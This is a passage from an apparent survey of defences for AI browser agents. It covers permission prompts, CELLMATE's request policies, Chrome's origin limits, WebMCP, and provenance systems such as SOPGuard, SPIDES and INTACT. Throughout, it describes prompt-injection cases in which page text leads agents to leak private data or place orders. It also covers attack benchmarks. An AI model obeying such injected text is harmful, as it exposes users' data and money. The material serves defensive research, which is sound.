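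Weng built a prototype of the analysis and the final comparison, but assumed that the secure channel and the system for intercepting every action already existed. Weng ran the prototype on 1,330 ways of abusing ordinary programs, taken from a public catalogue. It flagged 90 per cent of them, mostly by labelling them uninspectable. The other 10 per cent passed without a prompt, and all of them used programs on the prototype's list of trusted tools. On 28,798 examples of normal commands, it labelled 87 per cent uninspectable and let only 4.1 per cent run without asking.

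A longer list of trusted tools would mean fewer prompts but let more abuse through. Weng found no way to avoid this trade-off for software that examines only the command as it is about to run.

A payment form is easier to interpret than a command because the payee and the amount have their own fields. The browser can therefore describe many actions accurately where Weng's prototype could not. But somebody still has to decide which actions need a prompt, and the card's rules produced almost one prompt per legitimate task.

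### How people respond to repeated prompts

tianpan.co (2026) reports a figure from Anthropic that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic connected this with "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, since someone who read every request would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless. A better measure would be how often people approve the harmful ones.

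The little evidence on that is discouraging. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, which found that people rarely notice when an attacker uses a compromised agent to deceive them. It also cites Tang and colleagues, who found that supervising an agent on screen helped people avoid manipulative designs but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

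Irshad and colleagues draw on studies of browser warnings from 2008, 2013 and 2015 to conclude that warnings fail when people are used to them, don't understand them or are given a misleading description, and that clear, specific and accurate warnings work better. Those warnings concerned what people were doing themselves, but someone who delegates a task to an agent may not have seen the page and knows the action only from the confirmation prompt.

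Users could see many prompts. Google's two subscription plans allow up to 20 or 200 auto browse tasks a day. At the card's rate of 0.94 prompts per legitimate task, a user who reached those limits would see about 19 or 188 prompts a day. The test scenarios were also short, and a longer task might involve several forms.

*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) suggests designing agents to minimise requests for consent, partly because a single task can lead to many smaller actions across several services while the user is away. Irshad and colleagues keep most prompts but make the harmless ones easier to approve. Details the user supplied need a single tap, and the rest get a warning banner. Systems that track page content can ask only when untrusted data would reach a sensitive action.

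Claude in Chrome's automatic mode relies on the model to decide when to ask. This removes many prompts, but the user sees only the actions the model flags. Weng cites an independent test in which Claude Code's similar automatic mode missed a substantial share of risky actions, especially when it was unclear how much the user had authorised. The result doesn't transfer directly to the browser product, though unclear instructions are common there too.

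Even if the user sees fewer prompts, each one still needs to contain enough information for them to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* points out that this information may lie outside the action itself. For example, a confirmation card showing the right company and amount (£40) would look correct even if the agent had already paid the bill an hour earlier.

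The case for fewer, accurate prompts seems sound for users who give precise instructions. If they name the payee and the amount, the card rarely shows a warning, and a warning usually means something is wrong. Users who leave those details to the agent will also see the warning on legitimate payments, and may learn to approve payments despite it.

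## Limiting the browser's requests to what the task needs

Confirmation prompts stop the agent at each risky step. The browser could instead determine at the start what the task needs and refuse everything else. The user would then answer only one question, and a misled agent could do less harm. To do this, the browser must identify what each action does, which it can't do from the agent's clicks.

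### Why rules about clicks fail

A browser agent works by clicking, typing and scrolling, and the effect of each action depends on what the page shows. A click may open an email or delete it. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) imagine a rule that lets an agent click only at the coordinates (246, 1023). The rule would be useless, because that point could hold a different button on another site, on a smaller screen, or on the same page a minute later. They call this a semantic gap, a computer security term for the difference between the level at which people state rules (payments, emails) and the level at which software has to enforce them (coordinates).

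If an email assistant works through named functions, its developer can prevent it from deleting anything by leaving out the delete function. This doesn't work for a browser agent, which uses the same click action to read email and to delete it.

Rules about which pages the agent may open can also fail. In one attack, text in a GitHub issue led OpenAI's Operator to copy the user's private email address from Hacker News, where the user was logged in, and pass it to the attacker. Meng and colleagues tried to prevent this in another agent, Browser Use, by stopping it from navigating directly to Hacker News, but the agent could still search for the site on DuckDuckGo and click the result.

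An agent can change something on a website only if the browser sends the site a message, usually an HTTP request. For example, adding an access key to a GitLab account sends a POST request to the same address, whichever buttons the agent clicks. Meng and colleagues therefore check the requests instead of the clicks.

### Agent sitemaps and policies

A browser needs information about a site to work out what a request does from its method and address. CELLMATE, which Meng and colleagues built as a Chrome extension, gets this information from an agent sitemap published by the website. The sitemap lists every request that matters for security, with its method and address, a name for what it does, and a short description. Their partial sitemap for Amazon includes ViewCart, UpdateCart and PlaceOrder. An entry can also give the location of details that a rule might need, such as the order total.

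A policy allows a named action, forbids it, or allows it on a condition. For example, one of the Amazon policies allows PlaceOrder only if the total is no higher than a maximum taken from the user's task.

A bank's sitemap might include these entries:

| Request | Named action | Details a policy can use |
|---|---|---|
| GET https://bank.example/pay | ViewPaymentForm | None |
| POST https://bank.example/transfer | MakeTransfer | Payee, amount |
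| POST https://bank.example/payees | AddPayee | Payee |

For the £40 electricity bill, let *r* be a request, *P* the electricity company's account, and *n* the number of transfers the agent has already made. The policy is then

allow *r* if action(*r*) = MakeTransfer, payee(*r*) = *P*, amount(*r*) = £40 and *n* = 0

The condition on *n* stops the agent from paying the bill twice. CELLMATE can count requests because, as Meng and colleagues point out, an agent allowed to place an order under $50 could otherwise place two orders of $49.

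CELLMATE fixes the policy before the agent starts work:

1. **Find the websites.** A language model reads the user's task and lists the websites it names. If the user asks only to "purchase a coffee maker", without naming a shop, the agent gets no access.
2. **Choose the policies.** For each website, the model reads the task and the site's published policies. It picks the smallest set that is enough for the task and fills in any values, such as the maximum price.
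3. **Ask the user.** A dialog shows the chosen policies and values, which the user can change before accepting.
4. **Prepare the rules.** The extension turns the policies into a table that it can search quickly. It adds other servers that the site needs, for example to load pictures.
5. **Check each request.** The extension looks up every request before it leaves the browser, then allows it, blocks it or tests the condition. The policy stays the same until the user changes it.

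The model that chooses the policies receives no ordinary web content, so text in a review or an email can't influence the choice. If the agent later enters the payee from the injected text, the bank's page sends a MakeTransfer request with the wrong account, and the extension blocks it. The extension does this regardless of the button's label, and even if the page changes just before the agent clicks.

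The outcome depends on which policies the bank has published. If the bank offers only a limit on the amount, as in the Amazon example, a £40 payment to the attacker passes. A policy on the payee can use only what the request contains, often an account number, while the user probably typed a company name. If the user asked only to pay the electricity bill at this bank, the task contains no payee, so the user would have to supply one in the dialog.

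Some details are missing from the request. Amazon shows the basket total on the checkout page but doesn't include it in the order request, so the extension copies the total from the page and keeps it up to date. An agent that changes the quantity and orders immediately could still get a decision based on the old total. Meng and colleagues reduce this risk by slowing the agent down, but they say a general solution needs help from websites. Amazon already helps by disabling the checkout button until the total is correct.

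### How well CELLMATE chose policies

To test how well models choose policies, Meng and colleagues adapted 209 tasks from WebBench, an existing set of web tasks, adding realistic limits such as a maximum price. Two researchers labelled each task with the smallest sufficient set of policies. The table shows the share of tasks for which each model chose exactly that set. In the last two rows, which cover only the tasks with values to fill in, an answer is correct if both the policies and the values were right.

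| Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (149) | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| Travel (36) | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Version control (24) | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Retail, with values (32) | 84.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |
| Travel, with values (5) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The paper's headline figure of more than 94 per cent covers only the choice of policies. Paying the electricity bill also requires a payee and an amount, so the retail tasks with values are a closer comparison. Two of the three models each failed five or six of those 32 tasks. The test also scored only values of fixed types, such as numbers, so it left out company names. Newer models probably do better.

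Meng and colleagues describe three kinds of mistake in choosing policies:

- **Confusing one object with another.** A user asked for a sofa under $300 on a John Lewis wishlist. The model saw the price and chose a policy for the shopping basket.
- **Allowing too much.** When a user asks for a new GitHub repository, a model may add permissions for optional steps that the user never mentioned.
- **Allowing too little.** A user asked for a new board on Shein, a clothing site, and then for a different name for it. The model left out the permission to rename.

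Users notice when a policy allows too little, because the agent gets stuck. If it allows too much, the task still succeeds but an attacker can do more, and the user could detect this only by reading the dialog carefully. The paper doesn't give counts for the two kinds of error. A common cause of wrong values was that the user had implied a value without stating it, such as the quantity when a task began by adding one hair dryer to the basket.

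The models were also good at naming the websites. The main error was that GPT-5.1 left out the site in 14 of the 205 tasks that named only one. In the 136 tasks that named no site, each model wrongly supplied one between one and five times. One of these tasks was a question about a Sony television, for which models often named Sony's website.

### Attacks and delays

WASP, a public test of prompt injection against browser agents, has 21 attacker goals on two websites. Its injections are weak by current standards, so a defence could score well against them without doing anything. When Meng and colleagues repeated the test, fewer than 17 per cent of the injections succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and fewer than 7 per cent against the other models they tried.

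The test of CELLMATE therefore left out the injected text and used 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's goals on GitLab. Each script tried to carry out the attacker's goal directly, as an agent under the attacker's full control would. The goals included deleting projects, creating access tokens and giving the attacker access to a project. The user had asked only for a comment on an issue or an upvote, so CELLMATE allowed the agent to read and write issues. It blocked all 12 attacks.

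This result doesn't depend on how easily a model is fooled, so it should hold as models change. But all 12 goals required an action outside the policy, so the test shows mainly that the enforcement works. Meng and colleagues left out WASP's Reddit goals, in which the attacker mostly wants the agent to post phishing or harassment. Posting is a normal action on Reddit, and CELLMATE doesn't check what a post contains. Meng and colleagues also don't report how often real agents finish ordinary tasks under CELLMATE's policies.

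Without CELLMATE, a run of 11 page navigations on GitLab took 13.93 seconds on average over 30 runs. Adding CELLMATE increased the time by 7.25 per cent with a sitemap of 100 entries, about 10 per cent with 200 and 15 per cent with 300. These sizes are realistic, since GitLab documents roughly 190 functions. Even the largest sitemap added less than a fifth of a second per navigation, and an agent usually spends far longer waiting for its model.

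### Permitted requests with the wrong content

CELLMATE checks whether the policy permits a request, not whether untrusted text influenced it. An agent with permission to comment on GitLab issues could therefore follow instructions on a page and post the user's private data in a comment. A condition on the payee works well because the bill has only one correct payee. But nobody can list every acceptable comment in advance, so for free text the browser would have to track where the content came from.

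The extension also can't check WebSockets, which are connections that stay open and carry messages in whatever format the site uses. Many sites use them for live updates. The extension assumes that no other extension interferes with requests, and it handles only tasks that the user gives in a single instruction.

### Chrome's limits on where the agent acts

Google's design for the agent in Chrome requires no changes to websites. Parker describes two sets of origins that the browser keeps for each task. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and on read-writable origins it may also click and type. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unrelated origins, such as advertisements. If an attacker takes control of the agent, the agent can send out only what it was allowed to read, and only to origins where it was allowed to act.

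In Chrome, a "gating function" that isn't exposed to untrusted web content decides which origins are relevant to the task. The model that plans the agent's steps can propose a new origin but can't add it. Chrome also checks the destination when a page tries to send the agent to a new origin. An agent could leak private data by writing it into a web address, so Chrome lets the model write only addresses that are known and public.

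A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each action that the planning model proposes and vetoes those that don't serve the user's goal. After a veto, the planning model gets feedback and tries again. If it fails repeatedly, the planning model can return control to the user. The critic receives only "metadata about the proposed action", so text on a page can't reach it directly.

These limits would stop many forged actions. If the user asked for a recipe summary and a page tried to send the agent to the user's bank site, the gating function should block the request because the bank has nothing to do with the task.

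Paying the electricity bill is harder to protect with this limit, because the agent has to type on the bank's site. The bank's origin is therefore read-writable, and the limit permits a payment to anyone. Meng and colleagues similarly object that Chrome's two modes are coarse. An attack can also stay on a single origin, as the "Buy Now" attack on Claude in Chrome did.

The critic would then have to catch the wrong payee. Parker doesn't specify whether the metadata given to the critic includes the text that the agent types into a field. The critic needs the payee's name to check it against the user's request. Including the name would expose the critic to text that the attacker chose, though a name leaves little room for an instruction. In *Chrome prepares to deploy AI ‘agents’*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation describes the critic as "essentially another model", and it can make mistakes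 even when nobody has manipulated it.

It is also unclear how the gating function decides that an origin is relevant. Paying a bill might require the bank, the electricity company's site and the user's email, where the bill arrived. A function loose enough to admit all three might also admit a convincing imitation of the company's site, but a stricter one that blocked the email would leave the agent unable to find the bill. Google has published neither the function's criteria nor its error rate, so outsiders can't compare it with CELLMATE's choice of policies.

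Chrome's first version included only the read-writable set, and Google planned to adjust the rest as it learned how the limits affected real tasks. Early in 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome's agent could still read frames from other origins, which is consistent with this partial implementation.

### Tools that websites declare for agents

WebMCP, the draft interface for agent tools, supplies some of the meaning that clicks lack. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of inputs. When an agent calls a bank's make_transfer tool, the browser passes the payee and the amount to the page, and the page's own code makes the transfer in the user's session. Google (2026) explains that the site declares what a button or field is for, so the agent no longer has to work it out. A site can also turn an existing form into a tool by adding a few attributes.

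Sites can attach hints to their tools. In advice to websites that it updated in September, Google (2026) describes three:

- **readOnlyHint** marks a tool that changes nothing.
- **consequentialHint** marks a tool with serious or irreversible effects, such as transferring money, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first.
- **untrustedContentHint** marks a tool whose output may include text from outside the site or from its users.

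A browser could use the tool's name and values to describe a transfer clearly to the user, without interpreting a form. The description is only as reliable as the site that wrote it, because the tool runs ordinary page code that can do something other than what is described. This risk is small with the user's own bank but matters on an unfamiliar site.

WebMCP doesn't limit what an agent does. Microsoft's *Expose site actions to AI agents with WebMCP* (2026) notes that an agent can still use the site's other controls. If an agent had an attacker's account as the payee, it could pass that account to the make_transfer tool or type it into the site's existing form, and the money would go to the attacker either way.

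The tools also give attackers new places to inject text. Google (2026) warns agent developers that a hostile site can hide instructions in a tool's name, description or inputs. An honest site's tool can also return text written by strangers, such as comments. Google considers it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself", and recommends limiting the agent to relevant origins and confirming actions with the user. Developers should assume that a tool changes something unless its description or its readOnlyHint clearly indicates otherwise. That exception helps with honest sites, but a hostile site can attach the hint to any tool.

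Google also suggests a critic model that compares each tool call with what the user asked for. Judging tool calls should be easier than judging clicks, since the payee and the amount are separate, labelled values.

WebMCP is still an experiment. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* schedules the end of Chrome's public trial for version 156 and estimates general release in version 157. Microsoft offers a trial in Edge and warns in its documentation of 2 December that the design may change. ChatGPT's built-in browser also supports WebMCP, according to *WebMCP connects the Web to AI Assistants and Agents* (Nabors, 2026). Nabors also lists several functions that had been removed from the draft or moved since March.

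Reviewers at W3C disagree about whether such an interface should come before better protection for agents. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the public record of a review by W3C's architecture group, shows that in June Mozilla was watching the proposal and WebKit opposed it. Matthew Atkinson, a reviewer, feared security and privacy holes "for which there is no known solution". Dominic Farolino of Google replied that agents can already misuse ordinary forms, so the protection has to come from another layer. Atkinson answered that an addition to the web should improve on the present situation. Farolino's point holds for the electricity bill, where a payment to the wrong payee goes through with or without WebMCP. But it also means that WebMCP can't provide that protection, however precisely sites describe their tools.

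### Who would write the policies

CELLMATE works only on sites that have a sitemap and a set of policies written for them. Meng and colleagues expect a site's developers to write these, because they know what each request does and already maintain security settings such as Content-Security-Policy. They compare the effort to writing documentation for programmers. For their tests, they wrote a sitemap by hand covering 51 GitLab functions. This work was fairly systematic, and software could do part of it, because GitLab's code already links each address to the function that handles it.

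The sitemap then has to be updated as the site changes. A new feature may add a request, and a redesign may move the total that a policy reads from the page. If the sitemap lacks a request or describes it wrongly, the user has only the protection that exists today, probably without noticing. Developers have made similar mistakes with CSRF tokens.

Meng and colleagues doubt that websites will soon build separate interfaces for agents, noting that most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. Sites may also be slow to adopt agent sitemaps, but a sitemap takes less work than a new interface and protects a site's users even if no other site has one.

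Sites also differ in how much they would gain from publishing limits. A bank has good reason to limit fraudulent transfers, and could enforce the same limits on its own server. A shop has less reason to publish a spending limit because it earns more from larger orders. Meng and colleagues argue that better protection would attract customers, which seems most likely for large sites that many people already use through agents.

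Outsiders could write the policies instead. Meng and colleagues mention the volunteers behind EasyList, a widely used ad-blocking list, and the administrators of company computers. Administrators seem more promising because they control the browser and their staff may depend on only a few important sites. Volunteers would usually learn of a change to a bank's payment form only after it broke the policy, and users would have to trust them with rules about their money.

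WebMCP gives sites a commercial reason to describe their functions, since agents may complete more purchases on sites with good tools. But Chromium's developers worry that some sites will have to build the same functions twice. Tool lists also can't replace sitemaps, because a site declares tools only for what it wants agents to do. A bank that offers a tool for paying bills has little reason to offer one for changing the account's recovery address, yet a sitemap that omitted that request would leave it unprotected.

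## Tracking which page content influenced an action

CELLMATE's policies do not stop an agent from including private data in a comment it is allowed to post. To catch this, the browser needs a record of which party supplied the content, known as its provenance, and must update that record as the agent copies, summarises and combines what it has read.

### Two labels on a shop page

Security researchers call this information-flow control. *Flowsh* (2026) applies the idea to agents that type commands. It describes software that labels each input, passes the labels on as the agent uses the data, and checks them before every action. An integrity label records whether the content may steer the agent's actions, and a confidentiality label records who may receive it.

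In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) illustrate the labels with a small shop page that shows a product at £79, the latest customer review, and the last digits of the user's saved card.

| Part of the page | May it steer actions? | Who may receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Product name and price | Yes (trusted) | Anyone |
| Customer review | No (untrusted) | Anyone |
| Last digits of the saved card | Yes (trusted) | The user and the shop |

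Labels combine cautiously. If the agent writes a text based on several pieces of content, the text is trusted only if every piece is. The only parties that may receive it are those that may receive all the pieces:

*R* = *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ

A sentence about both the review and the card is therefore untrusted, and only the user and the shop may receive it.

Two rules then apply to the agent's actions:

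- **Trusted action:** no untrusted content may influence a consequential action, such as placing an order.
- **Permitted flow:** data may go only to parties that its label allows.

A common policy allows an action that only sends data if nothing untrusted influenced the agent's decision or if the recipient is on an approved list. For example, if nothing untrusted influenced the agent, it may send the user's address to a courier that isn't on the list, because the decision presumably came from the user.

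Recognising an attack is difficult, and neither rule requires software to do it. Both treat a sincere review as untrusted, just like one with hidden instructions. But a user who asks for the best-reviewed earphones wants the reviews to influence the purchase, and the trusted-action rule blocks that purchase unless the user approves it.

Much of this work on agents began with CaMeL, a 2025 system for assistants that work through named tools. As *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes it, one model writes the whole plan as a program before it sees any outside content. A second model, which can't act, reads the emails or pages, and an interpreter runs the program and restricts where data may go. Injected text can change a value in the program but can't add a step. The paper extends this design to agents that operate a computer from its screen, where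 the planner has to prepare for anything that might appear, such as a cookie banner. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four for an assistant that uses named tools. The best version kept up to 57 per cent of the original performance on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks, when it had five attempts at each. The extension left out CaMeL's restrictions on data because a click has no fixed meaning on which to base them. An attacker could therefore still use a fake cookie banner to make the program follow a branch written for real ones. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering.

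### SOPGuard and the origin of data

SOPGuard labels what an agent reads with the origin of the page it came from, the simplest label a browser has. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, 2026) built it because agents remember what they read. An agent that has checked a bank statement may still have the statement in its context when it opens a forum. An instruction in a forum post can then lead the agent to put the statement in a reply, even though the forum's scripts could not have read the bank's page.

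The SOPBench benchmark measures how often this happens. It pairs ten kinds of site that hold private data, including banks, airlines, email and pharmacies, with five sites where the data could leak: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. The agent does an ordinary task on the first site, then another on the second, where the page contains injected text. The test counts a leak only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted, so it misses partial leaks. Most of the pages are imitations with invented data.

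Wang and colleagues tested five browsers and agents with six models. With GPT-5.4 in BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, the leak rate ranged from 3 to 100 per cent depending on the pair of sites. The lowest rate was for data leaking from a personnel system to Reddit, and it rose to 49 per cent when another model refined the injected text over several rounds. ChatGPT Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, including 29 of the 30 with Google Forms. Google Forms may be especially effective because the attacker can own the whole page and forms normally ask for information.

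Some leaks happened without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked the agent to summarize the page in a text box on that page, the agent copied the frame's data into the page every time. Whether this is a fault is debatable, since the user had asked for a summary of everything. The agents leaked nothing when they visited separate pages without injected text.

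SOPGuard adds four steps to the agent's work:

1. **Label what the agent reads.** The browser stores each piece of content with the origin of its page.
2. **Carry the labels along.** When the agent produces something new, such as a total or a summary, the model identifies the stored items it used. The new text gets all their origins.
3. **Compare before writing.** When the agent is about to type text into a page, the browser checks whether the text has any origin other than that page's.
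4. **Ask the user.** If so, a pop-up names the origins involved, and the browser waits for the user to approve or deny the transfer.

In symbols, let *J* be the stored items that the agent used to write the text *x*, and *O* the set of origins of an item. Then

*O*(*x*) = the union of *O*(*j*) for all *j* in *J*

and the browser asks if *O*(*x*) contains any origin other than the destination's. SOPGuard could avoid relying on the model in step 2 by giving every new text the origins of everything the agent had read. But after a few sites, almost anything the agent typed would then trigger a question.

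With SOPGuard, BrowserOS had no violations on SOPBench. It did about as well as before on four sets of ordinary tasks and took 2.07 to 5.79 per cent longer. A transfer that the user approves doesn't count as a violation, so the result shows that the browser asked whenever it should have, but not what people would answer.

The zero also depends on the model naming its sources correctly. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 nearly always did, with an average overlap with human labels of at least 0.955 out of 1, but the smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. The model that names the sources has also read the injected text, so an attacker can use that text to try to persuade it that the data came from the current page. When Wang and colleagues tried this, handwritten attacks hardly ever worked. Refined attacks worked slightly more often but needed many more attempts.

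Another approach is to scan pages for injected text, but none of the five detectors tested had low rates of both misses and false alarms. WebSentinel, for example, missed almost no injected pages but flagged 6 to 44 per cent of clean ones, depending on the site.

For the £40 electricity bill, SOPGuard would ask the user before the agent typed a payee from another site into the bank's form. It would ask even if the payee came from a genuine bill in the user's email, although the pop-up would then name a different source. But SOPGuard only checks text that the agent writes, so it would have had nothing to check in the "Buy Now" attack on Claude in Chrome, where the agent clicked a button and typed nothing.

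### Why the origin is a poor boundary

On the shop page, the review, the price and the saved card all have the shop's origin. Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the same-origin policy for agents is not enough to protect users, because private data and public places can share an origin. They also argue that it is not necessary, because many legitimate tasks have to move data between sites.

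Zverev and colleagues tested both claims. In one attack, a direct message on a social network contained instructions for the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the public profile on the same network. SOPGuard never prompted the user, and the attack succeeded in all 25 runs. In a legitimate task, the agent had to copy a loudspeaker's name from one site to another to check a discount. SOPGuard interrupted the user in all 25 runs, while SPIDES, the researchers' own system, interrupted the user in only four.

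The evidence that the policy is insufficient is hard to dispute. The claim that it also asks unnecessary questions is less clear-cut, because an unnecessary question does less harm than a leak, and SOPGuard asks few questions overall. Users gave an average of 0.22 approvals per completed task with SOPGuard and 1.84 with SPIDES, which asks more often because it checks more kinds of action.

### Hiding text that strangers wrote

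SPIDES builds on Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), an earlier defence presented in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). Before the agent sees a page, UCM hides every part that outsiders may have written and shows a placeholder, such as "review", instead. If the agent needs something from the hidden text, it asks a second, isolated model. The answer must be a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list, so it cannot contain an instruction.

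UCM preserved the agents' performance on 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the usual cost. On GitLab, the agents failed some tasks that needed free text from a page, such as saying which feature an issue requested. Their performance recovered when the user could approve such text individually.

An answer of the right type can still be wrong. If the agent is looking for a particular project, an attacker's page can lead the isolated model to name the attacker's project instead. Nikolić and colleagues treat this as a known limitation and suggest adding rules about actions.

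SPIDES adds such rules, together with the confidentiality label. The user keeps a list of trusted sites, and the operators of those sites label the elements of their pages. Everything on other sites counts as untrusted and public. The agent's working text has a label too, which is trusted and public at the start. SPIDES then works as follows:

1. **Hide.** The software replaces part of a page with a numbered variable if showing it would make the label on the working text stricter.
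2. **Use hidden values.** The agent can type a variable into a form without seeing its content, or pass it to an isolated model. The isolated model's answer becomes another hidden variable.
3. **Reveal.** The agent can also open a variable. The working text then takes on the variable's restrictions and keeps them.
4. **Check.** Before each action, the software applies the rules below and asks the user if the action fails them.

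| Action | When the agent may proceed without asking |
|---|---|
| Reading a page | Always |
| Clicking, submitting or opening an address on a trusted site | Nothing untrusted is in the working text or the action's inputs |
| Doing the same on another site | Nothing untrusted is involved, or that site may receive the data |
| Filling in a field without submitting, on any site | Nothing untrusted is involved, or that site may receive the data |
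| Running scripts | Never, and SPIDES blocks this without asking |

The software can't determine what a click will do, so it treats every click on a trusted site as if it might spend the user's money. The rule for other sites is looser because Zverev and colleagues assume the user has no accounts there.

If the user asks the agent to buy the £79 product, the agent never sees the review and can click the order button without the user's approval. If the user also wants it to consider the review, the agent has to open the variable that contains the review. After that, every click on a trusted site needs the user's approval, even one that only opens the next page.

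SPIDES would let the agent pay an electricity company that the user named. If the agent had read the payee's name in an untrusted email, SPIDES would ask first. The outcome is less clear when the agent enters a hidden payee in the form. The rule for filling in a field is looser than the rule for clicking the pay button, and the published rules don't specify whether the later click also counts as using the hidden value.

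### Tests on 28 imitation websites

Existing benchmarks had no labels on page elements and no harmless tasks that cross origins, so Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet. It has 470 pages across 28 linked websites, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. It includes 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which move data between origins, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks try to trigger an unauthorised action and half try to leak data. The attacker may run a website, post on a legitimate one, or control a frame such as an advertisement.

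The tests assume a worst-case attacker. In 50 of the attacks, once the injected instruction reaches the main model, the test software replaces the model's response with the actions the attacker wants. This bypasses any resistance the model has, so attack success rates are much higher than they would be against a current model. In the other six attacks, the attacker supplies false data that the task depends on, and the software leaves the model's response unchanged.

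The table shows results for five models. The paper reports task completion separately for tasks in which the agent's choices depend on untrusted or private data and tasks in which they do not, and the table combines the two.

| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | With UCM | With SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 68% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 43% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 49% | 67% |
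| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 58% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 56% | 82% |

SPIDES blocked every attack and completed between 67.1 and 86.1 per cent of the tasks. Between 53.2 and 73.2 per cent of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, and 4.6 to 6.8 per cent succeeded against UCM. UCM stopped all injected instructions but only about half of false-data attacks, the weakness Nikolić and colleagues had described.

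Opus 5.5 did better with SPIDES than without it because hiding documents that contained passwords or phishing messages prevented its provider's safety filters from blocking some responses. SPIDES reduced task completion by 5 to 11 percentage points for the two GPT models and Sonnet 5.

SPIDES's perfect score also depends on how the user answers its approval requests. The tests assumed an ideal user, who approved every request in the harmless tasks and refused any that the attacker had influenced. A real user who approves almost everything out of habit would let some attacks through. The requests come up regularly, because agents opened an average of between 1.10 and 2.73 hidden variables per task.

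Zverev and colleagues also compared the defences at the same level of protection by making the others require approval wherever SPIDES would. SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard and UCM on every model when the user gave at most eight approvals. It cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42 per task, roughly double the cost of an agent without a defence.

The confidentiality label also can't distinguish a user's private settings from their public profile on the same social network, because it lists sites, not people. In the attack on the recovery address, SPIDES let the agent type the address into the profile and stopped only the click that would have saved it. SPIDES works from a text version of each page, so it would need changes for the many agents that rely on screenshots.

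### INTACT and the real author of an element

Site operators don't always know what is on their pages. A shop may load scripts from advertisers, payment companies and analytics services, and these scripts can add elements that the browser treats as the shop's own. INTACT, which Iqbal built, records which party wrote each element.

INTACT runs on ordinary Chromium. Before a page's own scripts start, it wraps the functions that scripts use to create or change elements. Whenever a script calls one of these functions, INTACT records the calling script and the party that script came from. If INTACT can't identify the script, it treats the change as untrusted.

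Iqbal tried this on the front pages of 1,270 websites in September 2026. On average, the browser's standard method attributed 10.0 per cent of a page's elements to third parties, while INTACT attributed 22.7 per cent. Across all the pages, the standard method wrongly attributed 58.7 per cent of the third-party elements to the site, and 92.2 per cent of those that could submit a form. Chrome's limit on frames from unrelated origins wouldn't apply to these elements, because they are in the site's own page.

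INTACT also changes how the agent plans. An ordinary agent reads the whole page at once, so text in one place can direct a click in another. INTACT first picks out the part of the page that the task needs, then shows the model one element at a time. For each element, the model receives only:

- the user's request
- the element's own text and code
- a list of the operations it has already chosen, without any text from other elements
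- a note on whether the element is inside a form.

The model outputs whether the task needs this element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select something. INTACT's software attaches this output to the element, so the model can't name a different target. The software rejects any action the element doesn't support, such as a click on plain text, and prompts the user before acting on a third-party element.

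On the shop page, the review's text therefore affects only the decision about the review and can't make the agent press the order button. This should also help against the "Buy Now" attack, since the model would see only the button and a request for a summary of reviews.

### How INTACT performed

Iqbal inserted one attack into each of 1,091 real pages and told the model to obey any injected instructions. A conventional planner that read the whole page followed 73.1 per cent of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8 per cent got past the planner, and these could at most trigger a request for the user's consent.

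Attacks that told the agent to use another element on the page got past the planner in only 8 of 545 cases, while attacks that supplied a field or button for the agent to use did so in 132 of 546. Most of these 132 cases involved a "Continue" button that, on its own, looked like the next step of a form. The user would then have to decide about the button, which looks plausible to a person too.

Consent requests would be fairly rare in normal use. The plans for 979 of the 1,091 harmless tasks involved no third-party element. In 58 of the other 112, the element belonged to a cookie-consent service, and in 22 it came from a domain the site uses for its own files, so asking for consent would have been pointless.

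Iqbal estimates that planning one element at a time disrupts 3.7 per cent of tasks. This is the share for which a language model rated the conventional plan suitable and INTACT's unsuitable. The same model had made the plans, and nobody carried them out. The model was also uncertain about roughly a third of the plans of each kind, so 3.7 per cent is probably too low. By another measure, 10 per cent of INTACT's plans were unsuitable, compared with 4.9 per cent of the conventional ones.

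INTACT is also slow. A typical plan took 83.2 seconds and 55 calls to the model, while the conventional planner took 2.5 seconds and one call. The extra cost is only about a quarter of a cent per task. Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would reduce the time to 12.5 seconds but has not built that version.

Some tasks don't fit the method. The planner can't compare two prices, because it never receives both. If the user named an electricity company, the planner could pay it, and a name from another page couldn't affect what goes in the payee field. But if the user asked only to pay the bill, the planner also couldn't take the company's name from an email. Iqbal doesn't consider attacks that span several pages.

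### Who supplies the labels

Each system depends on someone or something to label the content, and a wrong label can let an attack through or get in the user's way.

| System | Who supplies the labels | If a label is too trusting | If a label is too strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | The browser records origins, and the model says which ones apply to new text | Data moves to another site without a question | The user gets a needless question |
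| UCM | The site, or a model that examines the page's structure | Injected text reaches the agent | The agent can't read something it needs |
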